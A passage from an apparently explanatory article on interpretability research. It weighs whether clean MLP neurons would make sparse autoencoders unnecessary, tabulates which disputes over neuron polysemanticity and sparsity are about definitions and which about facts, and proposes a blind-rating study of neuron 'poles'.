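If Linsefors is right, clean neurons would not make SAEs unnecessary. MLP neurons describe only what the MLPs compute. The residual stream has no neurons, so a researcher who wants to decompose it still has to choose a set of directions.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Several of these disputes would disappear if both sides defined their terms, while others need new experiments:

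| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the "John" neuron polysemantic? | Definition | Saying whether inputs or outputs must share a meaning |
| Are larger models sparser? | Definition | Saying whether sparsity is a share or a number |
| Does Tigges's model need 7.8%, 12% or 18% of its neurons? | Definition | Saying which neurons count |
| Does the router create the selectivity in that model? | Fact | The K-means check on the same model |
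| Do SAEs need fewer units than neurons at equal loss? | Fact | SAEs in place of every MLP's output, at the same rise in loss |
| Do MLP neurons compute in superposition? | Mostly fact | An agreed test that also finds superposition in networks built to have it |
| Do 90% of poles have one main job? | Both | A fixed cutoff and rule for "one job", then blind ratings |

The last question is the hardest because the answer depends on the definition. Before looking at the neurons, researchers could set two cutoffs, one for strong activations and one that includes weak ones, and define what counts as a related job. Raters would then judge a random sample of poles mixed with SAE latents and random directions from the same layers. With 300 poles, an estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 80%. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling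 study to test the 90% claim.
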